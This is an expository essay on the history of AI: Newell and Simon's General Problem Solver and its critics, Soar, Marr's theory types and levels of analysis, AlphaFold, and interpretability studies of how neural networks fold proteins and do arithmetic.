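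Newell divided the General Problem Solver into a core, which deals with objects and operators in the abstract, and a "task environment" for each kind of problem. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the task environment for logic 2,100, and the one for Missionaries and Cannibals 900.

### A logic problem, step by step

In symbolic logic, $\cdot$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", $\lnot$ means "not" and $\supset$ means "if … then". The problem is to turn

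$$L_1 = R \cdot (\lnot P \supset Q) \quad \text{into} \quad L_0 = (Q \lor P) \cdot R.$$

The first says that R is true and that if P is false, Q is true. The second says that Q or P is true, and so is R. They are equivalent, but GPS has to get from one to the other using a fixed set of rules. Newell and Simon used the problem in a 1961 paper on GPS, and Newell printed and explained a complete run in his guide:

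| Goal | Difference or operator | Expression now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transform $L_1$ into $L_0$ | Position: R is on the left, and should be on the right | $R \cdot (\lnot P \supset Q)$ |
| 2. Reduce that difference | The table gives rule 1 | |
| 3. Apply rule 1 | $A \cdot B \Rightarrow B \cdot A$ | $(\lnot P \supset Q) \cdot R$ |
| 4. Transform the result into $L_0$ | Connective: the left part has $\supset$, and should have $\lor$ | |
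| 5. Reduce that difference | The table gives rule 6 | |
| 6. Apply rule 6 to the left part | $A \supset B \Rightarrow \lnot A \lor B$ | $(P \lor Q) \cdot R$ |
| 7. Transform the result into $L_0$ | Position, within the left part: P comes before Q | |
| 8. Reduce that difference | The table gives rule 1 | |
| 9. Apply rule 1 to the left part | $A \lor B \Rightarrow B \lor A$ | $(Q \lor P) \cdot R$ |
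| 10. Transform the result into $L_0$ | None: the expressions are identical | |

Some rows cover more than one step. Rule 1 has one form for "or" and one for "and". At goal 2, GPS tries the "or" form first and rejects it because the main connective of $L_1$ is "and". Before starting goal 5, GPS compares the new difference with the first one. It goes ahead because a wrong connective in one part of the expression ranks as easier to fix than a wrong arrangement of the whole. At goal 6, the rule applied there strictly gives $\lnot\lnot P \lor Q$, and GPS cancels the double negation without setting up a goal for it.

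GPS could apply every operator in this run immediately. The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a later trace of the same problem, from Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972), in which GPS tries an operator that it can't apply immediately. That trace has sixteen goals, partly because it lists matching an expression to a rule's input as a separate goal. To remove the $\supset$, GPS first tries rule 5, which rewrites an "or" as an "and" with negations. But the expression has no "or" yet, so GPS would have to change the connective before it could apply the rule, and changing the connective was the purpose of applying the rule. GPS rejects the subgoal as no easier than the one above it and moves on to rule 6.

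### Comparing GPS with people

Many procedures would produce the same correct proof, so a psychologist can learn very little from the proof alone. Newell and Simon therefore asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems, recorded what they said, and compared the transcript with GPS's trace. They took the task from the psychologists O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson. The subjects had twelve rules for rewriting strings of symbols and did not need to know that the strings meant anything.

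The 1961 paper follows one student through part of a harder problem, turning $(R \supset \lnot P)\cdot(\lnot R \supset Q)$ into $\lnot(\lnot Q \cdot P)$. The student first thought of using rule 8, which drops one side of an "and", but gave it up because it would lose either the P or the Q. GPS tried rule 8 too, and abandoned it because the shorter expression had lost the Q. Both then set out to use rule 7, which needs the two sides to have a particular form, and both used rule 6 to change the connectives so that rule 7 might fit. This is a much closer match than agreement on the final answer, because the student and the program had the same subgoals in nearly the same order and made the same false start.

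The student applied rule 6 to both sides at once, whereas GPS could only handle one side at a time. The student later decided it would have been better to apply the rule only to the left side, and went back to do so. GPS could not reconsider an earlier step in light of later ones. Newell and Simon concluded that the program explained the student's behaviour on the task with five exceptions, some more serious than others.

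It is hard to judge how much this supports the theory. The transcript covered a short stretch of one person's speech, and Newell and Simon had studied similar transcripts while designing GPS, so some agreement was to be expected. A fair test needs people and tasks that the designers had not used. Newell and Simon later did much more of this work, on logic, chess and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. In a 1971 article based on the last chapter of *Human Problem Solving*, they described their strategy of starting with programs for single tasks and widening the range step by step. By then they were writing separate programs for individual people, which fitted the transcripts better than GPS but gave up some of its generality.

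### Eleven tasks

George Ernst, a doctoral student at Carnegie, tested the other goal in his 1966 thesis on how far GPS could be made general. He and Newell revised the thesis as a book, *GPS* (1969). They gave a new version of the program eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles: Missionaries and Cannibals, a father and his sons crossing a river, the Tower of Hanoi, a monkey that has to reach some bananas, three coins to turn over, water jugs, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were symbolic integration, proving a theorem in first-order logic, parsing a sentence, and completing a series of letters.

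GPS solved ten of the eleven problems. The eleventh was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg, which joined four areas of land, exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed in 1736 that no such walk exists. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges, but all four had an odd number. GPS searched for a walk and did not find one, but it could not look for a reason why the search must fail, which for a person is the interesting part of the problem.

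The Tower of Hanoi shows means-ends analysis at its best. A stack of discs of different sizes has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and no disc may sit on a smaller one. If GPS ranks the differences by the size of the disc that is out of place, it works on the largest disc first. That disc cannot move until all the smaller ones are on the spare peg, which is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves for $n$ discs, then

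$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

and this is the shortest solution. In a separate paper of 1969 Ernst worked out conditions under which GPS is bound to succeed. Roughly, it must be possible to rank the differences so that GPS can remove the hardest first and never bring it back while it works on the easier ones.

Missionaries and Cannibals is an exception to this pattern. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The obvious difference to reduce is the number of people still on the wrong side. But the shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and on the sixth a missionary and a cannibal both have to come back. A program that accepts only moves that reduce the difference will never make that crossing. GPS solved the puzzle by searching, with less guidance from differences.

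These were small problems. Ernst and Newell had set out to study generality and deliberately set aside power, the ability to solve hard problems. In their account, the two conflict because of how a program represents a problem. A richer notation lets the program accept more tasks but makes it harder to match objects, find differences and apply operators, which the program must still do. In another 1969 paper, Newell made a related point about what he called "weak methods", such as means-ends analysis, which require little information about a problem. They apply almost anywhere but usually perform poorly, whereas methods that require a lot of information do well on the few problems that meet their requirements.

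Memory also limited GPS. In the 1963 version, each goal took 100 to 150 words of memory, so the working space of about 16,000 words could hold little more than a hundred goals. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes an assessment that GPS was suitable only for modest problems and quickly used up its memory. According to the same passage, larger memories would leave "conceptual difficulties" in place. An ordinary laptop now has roughly a hundred thousand times as much memory as the 1963 machine had in fast storage, but nobody has made GPS a strong general problem solver by running it on one.

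### What was general about it?

In their 1965 conference paper "The Search for Generality", Ernst and Newell asked in what ways a general problem solver would have to be general. They distinguished the language used to state a problem to the program from the internal representation its methods work on.

First-order logic can express an enormous range of problems, so a program that accepts any problem stated in it is general in one sense, but the program may not be able to do anything useful with those problems. GPS aimed for a general internal representation, which is a stricter requirement because it has to express many kinds of problem in a form that one set of methods can exploit. A designer could get breadth more easily by joining a chess program, an algebra program and a logic program with a switch that sends each problem to the right one. This combination might look as general as GPS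 from outside, but it would use no common method across the tasks and would fail completely on a fourth kind of problem.

Newell had good reason to keep working on representation, because it was where GPS was most open to criticism. His essay "On the Representations of Problems" appeared in Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966).

Before GPS could start on a new kind of problem, a person had to decide what the objects were, write the operators, choose and rank the differences, and fill in the table of connections. The 1963 guide explains how to add a new task environment under about twenty headings. Someone who hears Missionaries and Cannibals in English has to work out that only the number of people on each bank and the position of the boat matter. With GPS, a person had to supply that analysis. In 1968 the computer scientist Saul Amarel showed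 how much the formulation of a problem could matter. He reformulated the same puzzle himself, in a series of steps, until solving it took hardly any search.

This objection is right about where much of the intelligence came from, but GPS still contributed something. Its designers never gave it the sequence of steps in the logic problem, and it found a workable sequence by a method that also works for the Tower of Hanoi. The objection does weaken the claim that GPS was general, because an expert had to prepare every new type of problem for it.

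### Knowledge instead of method

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, drew a more practical conclusion. From 1965 he worked at Stanford with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others on DENDRAL, a program that infers a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments. DENDRAL did well because chemists had supplied detailed rules about how molecules break up. In 1971 Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan argued that general problem solvers were too weak to support high-performance systems. They pointed out that even people, the best general problem solvers available, are weak outside their specialities. Feigenbaum later summed up the lesson as "in the knowledge lies the power", which became the founding idea of expert systems.

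Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the dispute over power and generality to 1965–75 and the one over search and knowledge to 1965–80. He called the second an "apparent paradigm shift" in AI. Newell admitted that he was a partisan in parts of this history, but he had good reason to write "apparent", because a program with knowledge still needs some procedure for using it and has to search wherever its knowledge runs out. Feigenbaum's argument was very good advice for anyone who wanted a useful program in 1971. It did less to answer Newell's original question, because it didn't explain how one mind comes to have knowledge of chemistry, chess and nursery schools, or how it uses each at the right time.

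### Dreyfus on how people find the problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against GPS as a theory of how people solve problems. He had criticised AI since 1965, drawing on Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein. He thought Newell and Simon had overlooked the most important part of their own evidence.

One of Simon's transcripts records a chess player who first notices that an opponent's rook is undefended and then works through some possible moves. Dreyfus accepts that the second part is a search that a program can carry out, which he calls "counting out". Checking every piece and its possible defenders to find the undefended rook would have used up too many of the hundred or so positions that, by Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a person considers before a move. Dreyfus says the player instead "zeroed in" on the rook, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board.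 He contrasts this with MacHack, a 1960s chess program that once considered 26,000 alternatives before a single move.

This is a strong criticism of GPS, which receives its differences in a ranked list, whereas much human skill lies in seeing what matters before any deliberate reasoning begins. But Simon had an answer. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose studies Dreyfus also discusses, had found that grandmasters could reproduce a chess position after seeing it for a few seconds, and that weaker players did worse. In 1973 William Chase and Simon reported that the masters' advantage almost disappears when the pieces are placed at random. They proposed that a master has learned tens of thousands of patterns, each of which can bring a plausible move to mind. If so, zeroing in is recognition, which a program can also do, although GPS had no mechanism for it.

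Dreyfus also thought that everyday common sense consists mostly of know-how, which no list of facts and rules could capture. By 1992 he regarded the attempt to get general intelligence from facts and rules as a "degenerating research program", a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Dreyfus used it for an approach that does well in a narrow area, spreads, and then stalls on problems its techniques can't handle. His main example was children's stories, which programs couldn't handle because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it.

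He was largely right about that approach, but much less reliable about what machines would need. He took the lack of master-level heuristics for chess as a bad sign for computer chess, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion by searching through vast numbers of positions. That win was not evidence for GPS as a theory of how people solve problems.

### The symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon gave their most ambitious statement of the idea behind GPS in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds structures made of symbols and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. The symbols can stand for things, including the machine's own processes.

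"Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as a person's, suited to the system's ends and surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They treated the hypothesis as empirical, like the claim that living things are made of cells.

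The claim of sufficiency is hard to test, because its defenders can always blame a failure on poor organisation. The claim of necessity is easier to refute. Dreyfus quotes Newell and Simon's admission that the main evidence for the hypothesis was "negative evidence", namely that nobody had a specific rival. Neural networks became a rival in the 1980s. They learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, and nobody writes rules that relate one feature of a situation to another. Dreyfus concluded that computers running such networks are not physical symbol systems.

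Today's large language models are networks of this kind, and they handle a far wider range of problems than any program in the tradition of GPS. The hypothesis could be defended on the ground that these models run on digital computers, which are symbol systems by definition, but it would then be true of anything a computer can do, including a weather forecast. A better defence is that a trained network may contain something like symbols which its makers did not put there. Whether it does depends on what happens inside the network. The claim that intelligence requires a symbol system now looks doubtful if, as Newell and Simon seem to have intended, the symbols must stand for things and the program must reason by manipulating them.

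### From twenty questions to Soar

Newell had also criticized psychology. In his 1973 paper "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win", he listed many experimental findings and complained that psychologists kept trying to explain them by settling one either/or question after another, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel, or whether learning happens in a single trial or gradually. Ten years later he described these dichotomies as substitutes for theories. He doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of the mind, however good the individual experiments were.

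He suggested that psychologists build complete models, which specify how the mind controls its own processes as well as what each process does. They could also study one complex task, such as chess, in depth, or write a single program that performs many of the small tasks they set in the laboratory. A standard intelligence test would be one such collection of tasks, and this idea is the source of the 1973 definition of AI by mental tests. The last suggestion repeats the goal of GPS and gives a scientific reason for it. A program that has to fit fifty experiments can't be adjusted for one of them without affecting the rest, whereas a theory that has to fit only one is easy to adjust.

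According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), Newell worked steadily from the autumn of 1955 onwards to understand the human mind through computer simulation, apart from four or five "diversions" that were substantial achievements in themselves. His last major attempt at this was Soar, which he began with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s and presented in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990).

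Soar is a production system. Its long-term knowledge consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". David Marr had criticised productions as a theory of the mind in the 1970s. At each step, all the productions that fit the situation take effect together and suggest operators, along with reasons for preferring one to another. Soar then chooses an operator. If it can't, perhaps because two are tied or no production suggests any, it has reached an impasse and automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve it. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new production, a process Newell called chunking, so the same impasse need not arise again.

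This design fixes two of GPS's weaknesses. GPS's programmers gave it three types of goal, whereas Soar creates a subgoal whenever it lacks the knowledge to continue. Given suitable productions, Soar can use means-ends analysis, among other methods, without anyone having programmed it as a fixed procedure. Soar also learns from its own problem solving, which GPS did not. Newell estimated that a production takes about ten milliseconds and a simple choice about a hundred, which gave predictions that could be compared with people's reaction times.

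He offered Soar as an example of a unified theory, without insisting that it was the right one. The psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice replied in 1995 that it was hard to tell which parts of Soar were claims about the mind and which were only details of the program. Any theory written as software has this problem. A theory with gaps won't run on a computer, so the programmer has to fill them, and a successful simulation doesn't show which of the additions were right.

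### GPS and AGI

GPS is an ancestor of artificial general intelligence in that its makers wanted a single system for many kinds of task. They treated each new kind of task as a test of that system rather than a reason to write another. They also separated the methods the program used on every task from the information it needed for a particular one. Automated planning still works this way. A modern planner takes one file describing the objects and actions of a domain and another describing the problem, and people usually write both by hand.

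Most people who use the term AGI expect much more than GPS could do. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* points out that GPS worked only on well-defined problems, which have a definite starting point, a definite goal and known ways to change one state into another. Very few problems at work are well defined when people first meet them. GPS also had no common sense and no way to learn a new domain, and nobody tried to measure whether it matched people across the range of human tasks. The eleven tasks, which Ernst and Newell chose for variety and kept easy, are not really comparable to modern measures of generality.

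Much of the encoding objection no longer applies to language models, because a user can describe a problem in ordinary English and the model can often identify what matters. Language models have also changed the argument between Newell and Feigenbaum. Both sides assumed that people would have to enter knowledge by hand, which would limit a program to detailed knowledge of only a narrow subject. A model that learns from a very large amount of text can have detailed knowledge of both chemistry and nursery schools.

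AGI research has mostly dropped the other goal, a theory of human problem solving. Newell and Simon counted it as a fault in GPS that the program handled one side of a formula at a time while the student handled both together, even though GPS was making good progress on the problem. A company that wants a machine to do most economically valuable work would have no reason to fix that difference.

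## Marr's goal of solving tractable information-processing problems

David Marr (1945–1980) was an English mathematician and neuroscientist who joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973 and worked there mostly on vision. *Artificial Intelligence—A Personal View* (Marr, 1977) gives the goal of AI as "to identify interesting and solvable information processing problems, and solve them". An information-processing problem is one of deriving one kind of information from another, such as the distances of objects from two flat images of them. Marr thought Newell and Simon were wrong to start by comparing a program's steps with a person's. He wanted to know first what problem the person was solving.

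Marr's goal is much more modest than passing for a person or solving problems of every kind. Researchers can reach it one problem at a time, without first defining intelligence.

### What counts as a result

Marr divided the solution to a problem into two parts. The *computational theory* is an account of what a system computes and why. The *algorithm* is a way of computing it. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound, into waves of different frequencies. If the signal consists of $N$ measurements $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the amount of frequency $k$ in it is

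$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

The formula defines the answer but doesn't specify how to compute it. Evaluating it term by term takes about $N^2$ multiplications, or a million for a thousand measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, produces the same numbers in roughly $N \log_2 N$ steps, or ten thousand. An optical method using a laser and photographic plates also produces them, by processing the whole image at once. Marr concluded that the difference between serial and parallel processing belongs to the algorithm and is not a deep property of the computation. If he was right, the psychologists Newell had criticised for asking whether the mind is serial or parallel were asking about algorithms before they had a theory of the computation.

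By his strict standard, a result in AI has four parts. His work on stereo vision with the physicist Tomaso Poggio, which Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, summarised, has all of them:

1. *Isolate a problem.* Each eye gets a slightly different image, and the shift between them depends on distance. To use the shift, the visual system has to work out which mark in the left image goes with which mark in the right. The psychologist Bela Julesz had shown that people can do this with pairs of random dot patterns that contain no recognisable object, so it is a separate problem from recognising things.
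2. *Form a computational theory.* Two facts about the physical world limit the possible matches. A thing is in only one place at a time, so each mark has at most one partner. Matter holds together, so distance varies smoothly almost everywhere in an image, except at the edges of objects.
3. *Build an algorithm.* Marr and Poggio designed a network with one unit for every possible match. Units that stand for rival matches suppress each other, and neighbouring units at the same depth support each other. The network settles only into states that obey both rules.
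4. *Demonstrate it.* They ran the network on random-dot images and it found the hidden shapes.

The demonstration showed that the algorithm works, but not that brains use it. Marr thought people might use a simpler method that scans the images in sequence. In 1979 he and Poggio proposed a quite different algorithm for human stereo vision, but they kept the underlying theory, with both of its rules about the physical world.

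Marr claimed that a computational theory, once established, never has to be done again. He thought this made progress possible, and compared such results to those in mathematics and the natural sciences. For example, his student Shimon Ullman asked when a viewer can recover an object's shape from the way its image moves. He proved that if the object is rigid, three views of four points that do not all lie in one plane are enough. Later researchers wrote better algorithms without having to prove this again.

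Marr admitted that it takes judgement to decide whether a theory is adequate. "Take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess, but it is not a theory of how to play. He compared this judgement to how mathematicians decide whether a theorem is substantial, and he was content to leave its basis unspecified, so the most important part of his standard depends on the taste of experts.

### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

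Marr called a clean computational theory of a problem, from which researchers can then devise algorithms, a Type 1 theory. He saw no reason why every problem should have one. Some problems are solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and he called this kind of solution a Type 2 theory.

Marr's main candidate for Type 2 was predicting how a protein will fold. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many influences act on the chain as it moves in liquid. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some influences out, so it will fail if most influences are crucial at some stage.

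In a footnote, Marr explained why the two types are the ends of a spectrum. Physics is often modular. Under normal conditions, one can calculate the electrical forces on an object without considering gravity, so each force can have its own theory. In protein folding, several influences matter at once and about equally. Many cases fall in between. For example, if one influence accounted for nine-tenths of the result, a theory of that influence alone would be nearly right.

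Marr's own theory of vision included a clean idea, that people represent a shape by something like a stick figure. But a program has to separate an object from its background before it can find the stick figure, and Marr suspected that this separation was several problems rather than one. If so, researchers would have to work out the relevant facts about images one by one, and each would improve the system a little.

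Marr also gave an example of a clean theory that failed. Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if they differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often two points a given distance apart are both dark. Julesz then found textures that differ in these statistics but still look the same, so the difference was not enough. In 1978 he and his colleagues found textures with matching statistics that people can tell apart, which refuted the original claim. Marr preferred a messier account based on several processes that group nearby marks together, and he told readers not to be too distressed about giving up the elegant theory.

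According to Marr, the principal difficulty in AI is telling whether a problem has a Type 1 theory, because "failure to find one does not mean that it does not exist". Finding such a theory settles the question, but researchers who haven't found one can't check all the theories that nobody has thought of. Writing a large program makes this harder, because the few decisions that matter for a clean theory can get lost among the hundreds of minor ones that any working program needs.

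He therefore judged Type 2 work more harshly. A clean theory is worth having even if the first program based on it is slow, but perhaps the only virtue of a large and clumsy set of processes is that it works, so "it is interesting only if it does". Many AI projects had produced big programs with little theory that performed badly or were unfinished, and he thought their lasting contribution was negligible.

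The rule is sensible, but it makes "Type 2" always a provisional label, because no evidence could conclusively establish that a problem is Type 2. The distinction is therefore much more useful for deciding where to put research effort than for classifying a particular problem. Marr advised researchers to pick problems that probably have Type 1 solutions.

### His verdicts on other people's work

Marr classed most of AI's history as exploratory. His examples included ELIZA, Evans's ANALOGY and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed typed English instructions to move toy blocks in a simulated world. He thought that, in retrospect, each was either too simple to be an interesting Type 1 theory or too complex and too poor in performance to take seriously as a Type 2 theory. He did not say which fault each one had, though SHRDLU was not simple. Perhaps the only successful Type 2 theory of the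 early period was David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings with shadows.

Marr still saw value in this early work. He thought researchers had to explore before they could ask good questions, and they had learned that the first twenty obvious ideas about intelligence were too simple or wrong. One early program for symbolic integration had also led to MACSYMA, a useful system for doing algebra. He thought the mistake was to overrate the early programs, partly because of outside pressure for quick results.

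A separate criticism of ELIZA was that it only mimicked a small part of human behaviour, without teaching anyone anything. Marr noted that Weizenbaum himself had come to agree.

Noam Chomsky had distinguished a speaker's *competence*, meaning knowledge of which sentences are grammatical, from the processes by which the speaker produces them. Marr said a theory of competence was exactly what he meant by a computational theory, but he doubted that English syntax had one. He suggested that the purpose of language is to turn a many-sided structure in one head into a string of words and back into a rough copy in another head. The rules of grammar might be no more than useful conventions for this tedious job. An abstract theory of syntax would then be an illusion, like Julesz's theory of texture, which fits most of the data without describing what happens.

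Marr was most critical of Newell and Simon's production systems. He thought they were badly designed as a programming language and couldn't believe that the brain would be burdened with them. His main objection was that Newell and Simon were studying a mechanism rather than a problem. He compared them to neurophysiologists who explained vision by Fourier analysis because it reproduced some visual illusions, although it was nearly useless for the main task of vision, working out what is in front of you. He argued that researchers who choose a mechanism because it resembles people end up with one "whose only recommendation" is that it fails where people fail.

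Marr's criticism is too harsh. A psychologist who wants to know why people lose track of a long sum has good reason to study the limits of memory, whether or not the sum is an interesting problem. The criticism is much stronger if the aim is to find out how anything could do the sum at all.

Marr advised researchers to study what people do well, fluently and therefore unconsciously, such as seeing. He found it hard to believe that a process could be so reliable without a sound method behind it. Problem-solving research had instead concentrated on things that people understand well but do badly, such as mental arithmetic, or on games like chess, where skill seems to depend on a huge store of knowledge. Marr did not doubt that people who do mental arithmetic are doing something well, "but it is not arithmetic", and nobody knew what it was.

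The advice has served vision research well, but fluency is not a reliable sign of a Type 1 theory, as Marr's own examples show. He suspected that syntax was Type 2, though people speak more fluently than they do almost anything else. Protein folding, another of his possible Type 2 examples, is also very reliable.

### The three levels

Marr is now better known for his levels of analysis than for his two types of theory. The 1976 working paper described four levels, which he called "nearly independent": the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry it out (such as adders and memories), and the basic components (such as transistors or neurons). In his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, he merged the last two, leaving three levels: the computational theory, the algorithm together with the representation it works on, and the hardware.

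A review of the book in The New York Review of Books explains why Marr put the computation first. Physiologists had found nerve cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines and bars at particular angles, and they assumed that the cells detected features of objects. On Marr's account, the cells probably measure changes in light intensity, which later stages use to locate edges. Both accounts fit the same recordings but differ on what the system is supposed to compute.

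The review also repeats Marr's example of a cash register, which adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them because of four things customers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items makes no difference, paying for them in separate piles makes no difference, and buying an item and then returning it costs nothing. According to the review, only addition satisfies all four. But a till that went back to zero every time the total reached £113 would satisfy them too, so the theory needs at least one more rule, such as that buying more never makes the bill smaller.

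With a Type 1 theory, researchers can complete Marr's top level, a description of what the system computes, without deciding anything about the lower levels. But in a Type 2 theory, that description is hardly any shorter than a description of how the system computes it. Marr therefore thought a Type 2 solution might reveal something about the hardware. If grammar is a set of conventions that evolved to run on a brain, their details may reflect the brain's limitations, and the only way to find out may be to implement those conventions.

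### Did AlphaFold bear him out?

Marr's test case, protein folding, now has a solution of sorts. In CASP, a blind experiment held every two years, research groups predict unpublished protein structures. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, was far more accurate than any earlier system. It passes the protein's sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms, through 48 blocks of computation whose 93 million adjustable numbers were set by training on known structures. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, the program does not derive the structure from "a compact symbolic theory of protein folding".

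At first sight, AlphaFold fits what Marr expected. People had looked for a simple theory for decades, and the system that worked doesn't contain one that anybody wrote down. It is also justified by its performance, as he thought Type 2 work should be.

But he expected success to come from simulation. In 1977 he thought the most promising work was Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel's, which modelled the amino acids, their reaction to water and the random effects of heat, and ran until the chain settled. AlphaFold predicts the final shape from the sequence, using patterns in the structures of other proteins, without following the chain as it folds. This shortcut works for most proteins, though it should not be available if the interaction of all those influences really were its own simplest description. Marr had considered clean theories and sets of processes that researchers write by hand, but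 not a solution that a machine learns from examples, with no theory or simulation.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* treats these as separate problems and considers only the first largely solved. *When artificial intelligence meets protein research* likewise says that a comprehensive theory of folding from physical principles is still missing. AlphaFold also does poorly on proteins that lack a single fixed shape. For example, KaiB, a protein in the internal clock of some bacteria, switches between two folds, and AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts only one of them.

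*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* argues that, despite the missing theory, DeepMind has solved the problem in its basic form for most proteins, and it dismisses the objection that a solution implies understanding as a matter of semantics. Marr would not have agreed, because he thought the theory was the lasting part of a result. The article accepts that a sequence determines much more than a static shape, including how the protein reaches that shape and how it changes when it meets other molecules. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* notes that AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins combine with many other molecules but cannot explain why they do.

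The trained networks may still contain something like a Type 1 theory. *PairSAE* (2026) asks how far structure predictors have implicitly captured the physics and chemistry of folding, which nobody built into them. The best evidence so far comes from *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), in which Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues studied three networks: ESMFold, OpenFold (a copy of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1. In each network, they took the internal state for a stretch of protein that folds into a hairpin, inserted it into the computation for a protein with a helix at that place, and checked whether the output now had a hairpin there.

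When Lu and colleagues replaced the internal state throughout the network, the transplant worked in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful cases, they then replaced the state one block at a time. Information about individual amino acids mattered in the early blocks, and information about pairs of them mattered in the late blocks. The early blocks pass on chemical properties such as electric charge, and the later ones build up something close to a map of distances. When the researchers artificially gave opposite charges to two neighbouring stretches of helix, the networks tended to fold them into a hairpin, as a chemist would predict.

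The three networks differ in design and training, so what they share probably comes from the problem rather than the hardware, as Marr thought a computational theory should. This is still only a sketch of a theory, covering two of the simplest shapes, and most of the original transplants failed. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) goes further with ESMFold alone and describes the main part of the network as a circuit of named concepts. Known biochemistry supports about 73 per cent of the links between them. The rest could be errors in the analysis, quirks of the network or undiscovered chemistry, and it is hard to tell which.

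A more speculative study, Mehta's (2026) *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, suggests that AlphaFold 2 also learned something about how proteins unfold. Mehta weakened and slightly blurred the network's trained weights, a few blocks at a time. For ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, the predicted structure lost its internal contacts in the order that laboratory experiments had established. For KaiB, the method never recovered the missing fold. One success with a favourable protein is weak evidence, but more results like it could eventually show that folding has a simpler description than Marr supposed.

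### Arithmetic in neural networks

Addition is a good contrasting test because its computational theory is settled. A network trained to add has to learn its own algorithm, which researchers can then try to identify.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition. Given $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112, the network had to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

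They took the network apart and found that it adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for five values of $k$, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two points into the point for $a+b$, using identities from school trigonometry. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, one of these is
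$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi.$$
3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 when $c$ is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the five values for each $c$ and picks the largest total.

The network needs several frequencies because, for any single $k$, the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, and a little noise could push that above the right answer's score of 1. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at the others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Although nobody designed the algorithm, this is very close to what Marr wanted: a known computation, an exact algorithm for it, and a demonstration.

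*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and reports that similar networks often learn another, the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Small changes in a network's width or in how it uses attention can switch it from one algorithm to the other. This fits Marr's claim that one computation can have many algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, then argued that the two are versions of a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way, and the right answer is the one consistent with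 every group. Their account covers networks of several designs and depths. It belongs somewhere between Marr's top two levels, since it is more specific than "add and take the remainder" but does not specify how a network carries out each step.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a much less tidy mechanism in large language models. The study tested four models, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers do most of the computation, and most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds when the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither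 a proper algorithm nor memorisation.

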